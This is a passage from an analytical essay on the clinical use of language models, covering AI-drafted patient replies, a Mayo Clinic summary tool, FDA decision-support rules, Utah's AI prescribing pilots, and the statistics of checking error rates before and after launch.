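Reading unwanted drafts takes time. TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft takes another 27, and a clinician who reads five drafts to find one worth using spends 135 seconds on them. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the median time to respond as 331 seconds with drafts and 355 without, a saving of only 24 seconds.

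Time saved on one task can also go into another. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital in Groningen started from the draft in 58% of replies, a much higher share than at NYU. Using the draft made writing faster, but they spent longer reading before they acted, so their total time in the inbox stayed about the same. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, 122 physicians in San Diego read for longer, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies, but they valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of drafted replies. Time savings were inconsistent in the live pilots, but many clinicians felt less burdened, much as with AI scribes.

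Clinicians seem to be fairly good at rejecting bad AI-drafted messages. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had a language model check 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, but subtle omissions were slightly more common in the used drafts. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, but the researchers had chosen half of the 100 because the automated check had flagged them, so the rate among all drafts is probably lower.

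The tone of the drafts is uneven. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* found that some were respectful and restated the patient's concern, while others expressed rapport inappropriately or not at all. At NYU, physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so one style is unlikely to suit both.

A more serious fault is that models often give advice where a clinician would ask a question. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared clinicians' replies with drafts by three small models that had no special instructions:

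| Share of replies that contained | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

A doctor who wants to know where the pain is before saying anything else has to delete most of such a draft.

Clinical use of large language models is expanding anyway. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced in September that its clinicians use Epic's assistant to draft explanations of test results.

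### A daily summary for cancer doctors

Tools that need no extra effort get more use. *The Daily Dose* (Holmes, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts at five each morning at three Mayo Clinic campuses. It looks up each radiation oncologist's appointments, has GPT-4o summarise the patients' records and emails the summaries to the doctor. For new patients it also suggests clinical trials.

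A month after the launch, 55 of 110 recipients answered a survey, and 84% of respondents said they used the summaries at least a few times a week. But 22% said the summaries saved no time, and another 33% said the summaries saved them less than five minutes a day.

Holmes and colleagues calculate that the group saved a total of about 560 minutes a day. That total is possible only if the seven people who reported saving more than 20 minutes averaged about 46 minutes each. If they averaged 25, the total would be 415 minutes, or about 7.5 per respondent.

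Doctors found the summaries especially helpful when covering for colleagues. Some reported that summaries were wrong or left out critical information. The researchers didn't check the summaries against the records, so how often such errors occur is unknown. The high use is good evidence that doctors find the emails convenient, though the half who didn't answer may use them less.

### From a 20-point lead to 12 patients

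Suppose a model is right in 85% of test cases and doctors are right in 65%. Only the model is right in 25% of the cases, and only the doctor is right in 5%. A group of clinics with 10,000 visits makes the model available. Its clinicians use the model in 30% of visits, about as often as the doctors at UCLA used their scribes. They follow 40% of the advice that differs from their own plan, and 5% of those changes affect the patient's recovery.

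| Step | Only the model is right | Only the doctor is right |
|---|---|---|
| All visits | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The clinician uses the model (30%) | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The two disagree in this way (25% and 5%) | 750 | 150 |
| The clinician follows the model (40%) | 300 | 60 |
| The change affects recovery (5%) | 15 better off | 3 worse off |

The model helps 12 more patients than it harms, or 0.12% of the total. If 2% of patients would otherwise have had a bad outcome, as in the Kenyan trial, the model would lower that rate to 1.88%. A trial would need roughly 200,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a difference that small.

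The shares are invented, and real clinicians would probably use the model more in difficult cases, where it can help more. They may also follow bad advice more often than this. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a safety study in Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 59% of those visits, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

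Because the shares multiply, a clinic can gain more from wider use than from a better model. If clinicians used the same model in 90% of visits, the net benefit would rise from 12 patients to 36. If they instead switched to a model that was right in 93% of cases, the net benefit would rise only to about 17.

### Would newer models close the gap?

Published studies test old models. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. The NYU deployment ended in August 2024, and its results appeared 14 months later. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these studies may understate how much a current model could help the same people. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

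A better model would help with some causes of the gap more than others:

| Cause | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Test cases are unusually complete | No, but it could ask for what is missing |
| People give partial information | Largely, if it asks good questions |
| Tools go unused | Partly |
| Clinicians ignore good advice | Only a little, on present evidence |
| Saved time goes elsewhere | No |
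| Better decisions rarely change outcomes | No |

The evidence is most encouraging for cases where the model starts with partial information. *SymptomAI* (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to five styles of conversation about their symptoms. Sivanathan and colleagues report that models that interviewed users systematically before diagnosing did better than both models that let the user lead and clinicians who worked from the same conversations. *MedClarify* (2026) chooses each question by how much the answer should narrow down the possible diagnoses, which raised accuracy by up to 27 percentage points.

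Asking more questions doesn't always help. An earlier study found that telling a model to gather more history could lower its accuracy by up to 11.3%. But good design can improve replies without a new model. When Seegmiller and colleagues described to their models what a good reply contains, the share of drafts with a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%.

Better drafts would probably get more use. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians at the Mayo Clinic rate replies to 51 messages without knowing which system wrote each reply. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.27 for a system built on GPT-4.1 and 4.39 for one built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clinicians judged that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the others.

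The results may not be due to the model alone, because the Mayo systems could also search the department's cancer treatment database. The researchers also excluded messages that depended on attached images or unavailable earlier conversations, so this test too used unusually complete cases. They did not measure whether the drafts saved time, and a clinician still has to check a draft that needs no changes.

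Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that draft replies from the best models would spare clinicians 25–26% of their edits, about the same as drafts written by another clinician (24%). Clinicians disagree about what to write, so a better model may not spare them more edits unless it learns each one's preferences. These estimates are probably too pessimistic, because they count every difference from the clinician's own reply as an edit, and a busy clinician will often accept a reply she wouldn't have written herself.

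There is less reason to expect a better model to stop doctors from ignoring good advice, because the doctors in NOHARM ignored it even when it came from a 2026 model. Doctors might pay more attention to a model that rarely raised false alarms, but only once they had used it for some time.

In the worked example, a model that decided every case alone would help 100 more patients than it harmed, instead of 12, but only if it kept its 20-point lead when nobody had taken the history or examined the patient first. On that assumption, enthusiasts could argue that the clinician limits the model's benefit.

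Researchers could check part of the argument about old models quickly and cheaply by repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with a current model. This would show whether people now get more of the benefit of the model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios, data and code, and they paid participants £2.25 each, or about £3,000 in total.

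## What should be shown before a model is used on patients, and who checks?

In the United States, a company can sell doctors a language model that advises on treatment without first showing a regulator that it works, as long as the doctors can check the reasons for its advice. Hospitals therefore have to do much of the checking. They can find out whether severe errors are common by reviewing a fairly small number of cases, but showing that such errors are very rare takes more cases than most hospitals could review.

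### Which uses count as medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exemption has four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
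2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because clinicians don't have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also expects automation bias to be worse when people are in a hurry.

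The 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin and has a urinary infection shows how much depends on what the software does:

| What the model does | FDA's likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns her doctor that an antibiotic interacts with warfarin | Not a device | The doctor can look up the interaction |
| Lists suitable antibiotics and the guideline behind each | Not a device | The doctor chooses and can check |
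| Names one antibiotic because no other is suitable | A device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules | A single answer is a directive |
| Raises an alarm that she may have sepsis | A device | The decision is urgent |
| Reads a scan of her kidneys | A device | It analyses an image |
| Tells the woman herself which drug to take | A device | She isn't a health professional |

The FDA has been lenient about single answers since January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the agency's 2022 guidance imposed conditions the law didn't require.

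Retrieval-based tools can qualify for the exemption if they show doctors their sources. But the fourth condition requires only that doctors be able to check an answer, so a tool like CORA could meet it and still mislead them with a citation that only seems to support the answer. The FDA also recommends that makers describe the data and validation studies behind their software, which is difficult if the software runs on a general model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

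An AI scribe that only writes up a conversation makes no recommendation, so it is generally not a device. But some scribes also suggest diagnoses or treatments, so Angus, Khera and colleagues call scribes hybrid tools in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, a 2025 report from a *JAMA* conference. The FDA looks at each function separately, so a scribe's suggestions would have to meet the four conditions even if its notes did not have to. A scribe that diagnosed bronchitis from the sound of a cough would not meet them.

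An exemption doesn't mean the FDA has found a product safe. By 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,200 AI tools, mostly for medical imaging. But MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so FDA clearance can't yet help a hospital choose between language models.

The European Union is stricter about software that gives clinical advice. Its rules generally put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and an independent body must assess such products before sale. Prof. Valmed, the program tested on rheumatology cases, got its certificate this way. Software that only stores records or performs a simple literature search usually isn't a medical device. Great Britain still uses older rules, under which makers can often register low-risk software themselves. NHS England's 2025 guidance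 says that scribes which use generative AI to summarise are likely to be medical devices, so the same scribe may need registration in England but not in the United States.

### Prescribing in stages in Utah

Utah is testing AI systems that prescribe to patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular state rules for a company while it collects data. Doctors supervise these systems closely at first, and less closely later if the results are good.

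The first such company, Doctronic, began renewing prescriptions around the start of 2026. Its system covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Injectables are also excluded, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of review. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in phase three, a doctor checks a random sample.

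Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewing doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Without review, the AI would have renewed about 720 of every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor accepted.

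The 97% agreement rate overstates how well the system performed. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The company's doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a side effect that it hadn't asked about.

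The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and reviewers considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That may be sensible, but the 91% figure would then describe only the old version, so doctors should go back to approving every renewal until they have checked the new one.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after its launch, and argued that each renewal requires a new clinical assessment and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still approving every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026)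 urged strong safeguards.

The board's complaint about not being consulted was fair, and the state has since set up a joint working group with it. The board's clinical argument is weak against phase one but will be stronger in phase three, when most renewals will reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The added risk depends on how carefully doctors' offices handle renewals now, so the state should measure how well they do this too.

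In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health start treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 for a subscription, answer questions and upload photos of their faces. The system then chooses from a list of approved topical treatments, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. (It chooses from photos and structured data, so it is a less direct test of language models than Doctronic's system.)

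| Stage | Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample each week |

The second stage may run a little longer, since KSL says it covers about 500 further patients. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier cases.

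The law professor Sara Gerke pointed out to ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal law, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether the FDA had authorised it. It looks like a device by the FDA's criteria, because it analyses images and serves patients directly. Liability is also unsettled. Doctronic's contract with the state preserves patients' right to sue, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet decided whether the company behind an AI is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is.

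The main scientific weakness of both pilots is the lack of a comparison group. Acne often improves or worsens by itself, so even good monthly reports from Nolla won't show whether its patients did better than they otherwise would have. The company could fix this by randomly assigning some new subscribers to a video visit with a doctor and comparing the two groups' skin after three months.

### What a hospital can test before launch

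A hospital can start with a silent run, in which the model processes current patients' cases but staff don't see its output. Penda Health did something similar with its comparison group in 2025. McKinney and colleagues recommend using consecutive cases, so that nobody picks the easy ones, and keeping the same version of the model throughout. They also suggest running each case several times, because the answers vary, and checking results separately by age, sex and ethnicity. A silent run on live systems also shows how long the model takes to answer at busy times, which a test on old records can't show.

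The hospital then needs to compare the model with its own current practice. Reviewers should grade the model's output and the clinicians' work on the same patients without knowing which is which. The London and Dutch studies of discharge summaries suggest that the same model could be better than current practice in one hospital and worse in another.

Suppose 5% of the notes a hospital's clinicians write without an AI scribe contain a severe error. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10% with the scribe, reviewers need about 430 notes written with it and 430 written without it. To have the same chance of detecting an improvement from 5% to 4%, they need about 6,700 of each. Grading pairs of notes from the same visits can reduce these numbers. Most hospitals can therefore rule out a large increase in severe errors, but they can't expect to confirm a small improvement.

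They should also define a severe error before they start. Fox's audit showed that error rates depend heavily on the definition, so a hospital that chooses one afterwards can get almost any result it wants.

### How many clean notes support a claim

If the true rate of severe errors is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen notes contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So finding no severe errors in *n* notes supports only the claim that the rate is below about 3/*n*, which is the rule applied earlier to Pieces.

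The table assumes that reviewing a note takes five minutes and that the hospital produces 1,000 notes a day.

| Notes reviewed, none with a severe error | True rate could still be | Severe errors that rate would produce | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 a day | 8 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days | 2,500 hours |
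| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 1 every 100 days | 25,000 hours |

Supporting a claim like the one Pieces advertised would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. To support a severe error rate below 1%, a hospital would need to check about 300 notes if it finds no severe errors, about 470 if it finds one, and about 630 if it finds two.

These figures assume that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only half, 300 notes with no errors found support a rate below 2% rather than below 1%. Using a language model as the reviewer makes larger samples practical, but automated checks still miss most omissions. The sample also has to represent the whole hospital, because 300 clean notes from ten volunteers in dermatology would be poor evidence about an emergency department.

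The same arithmetic applies in Utah. If doctors find no serious mistake in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That evidence may be good enough for acne creams, because most mistakes with them do little lasting harm, but it would be far too weak for a system that started patients on warfarin.

### Rollout and updates

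Hospitals often introduce software one department at a time. They can turn this into an experiment with little extra effort by choosing the order at random, as the Wisconsin trial of scribes did with clinicians. If the keenest departments go first, the hospital can't tell whether the model or their enthusiasm caused any change in results. The hospital should also decide in advance what would stop the rollout, such as two severe errors that reached patients.

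Updates are harder to control, because a vendor can change the model without the hospital noticing. A hospital can keep a few hundred of its own past cases, run every new version on them before it goes live, and compare the results case by case. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes but makes 10 new ones. The total number of mistakes hardly changes, but staff who had learned where the old version was unreliable may not expect the new ones. To test each version before it goes live, the hospital needs a contract that requires notice of updates and lets it postpone them.

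After launch, reviewers can check a random sample of notes every week. If they check 50 notes and raise an alarm when they find two or more severe errors, they have a 72% chance in any one week of noticing that the severe error rate has risen from 1% to 5%. If the rate stays at 1%, they will raise a false alarm about once every 11 weeks. Smaller samples would make this trade-off worse.

A small clinic can't do all this, and Angus and colleagues describe considerable debate about who should. They note that most standards for medical AI concern safety or compliance, not whether patients do better. Hospitals could share the work. If ten hospitals used the same version in similar ways and each checked 300 notes without finding an error, their combined results could support an error rate below 0.1%. Public buyers could help by setting a minimum accuracy score, which Ontario failed to do.

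### How much proof to demand

People who want to move quickly argue that delay also harms patients. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told KSL that the state has too few health workers, long waits and high prices. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that Americans' failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that about 30% of the problem comes from trouble getting the prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs, so an AI that renews prescriptions can solve only part of it.

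The Kenyan trial gives a better idea of how much harm waiting might do. If its best estimate is right, two years without AI Consult would mean about 4,000 additional treatment failures at Penda's clinics. At the least favourable end of the interval, the same delay would prevent about 800. On those numbers alone, Penda has good reason to use the model while it collects more evidence.

One reason for caution is that a useless tool also does the most harm where care is scarce. If AI Consult didn't help patients and took up one minute per visit, Penda would lose about 6,700 working hours a year, equal to three or four full-time officers. Tools are also hard to withdraw once they have spread. Angus and colleagues mention a sepsis alert that hospitals adopted before any peer-reviewed evaluation. It turned out to miss many cases and raise many false alarms. They add that negative findings about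 consumer health apps don't seem to have slowed the market. And once every clinician has a model, researchers can't easily find a comparison group.

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about regulating generative AI in medical devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper isn't guidance and proposes no change in policy. The paper judges risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

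That exchange is reasonable only if somebody does the monitoring and can take the product off the market. It suits a tool whose mistakes are visible and reversible, such as a poor choice of acne cream, but is much less suitable for a sepsis alarm, because patients could die before the monitoring revealed a problem.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a randomised rollout lets some patients have the tool at once and still produces evidence. Detecting a benefit as small as the Kenyan trial's best estimate would take about 40,000 patients. Penda sees that many in under six weeks, although enrolling and following them at the pace of the 2025 trial would take more than a year. Utah could also test its argument about access by asking Nolla's patients what they would have done without the app. If most would have seen a doctor within a week, patients would lose little by waiting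 for better evidence.
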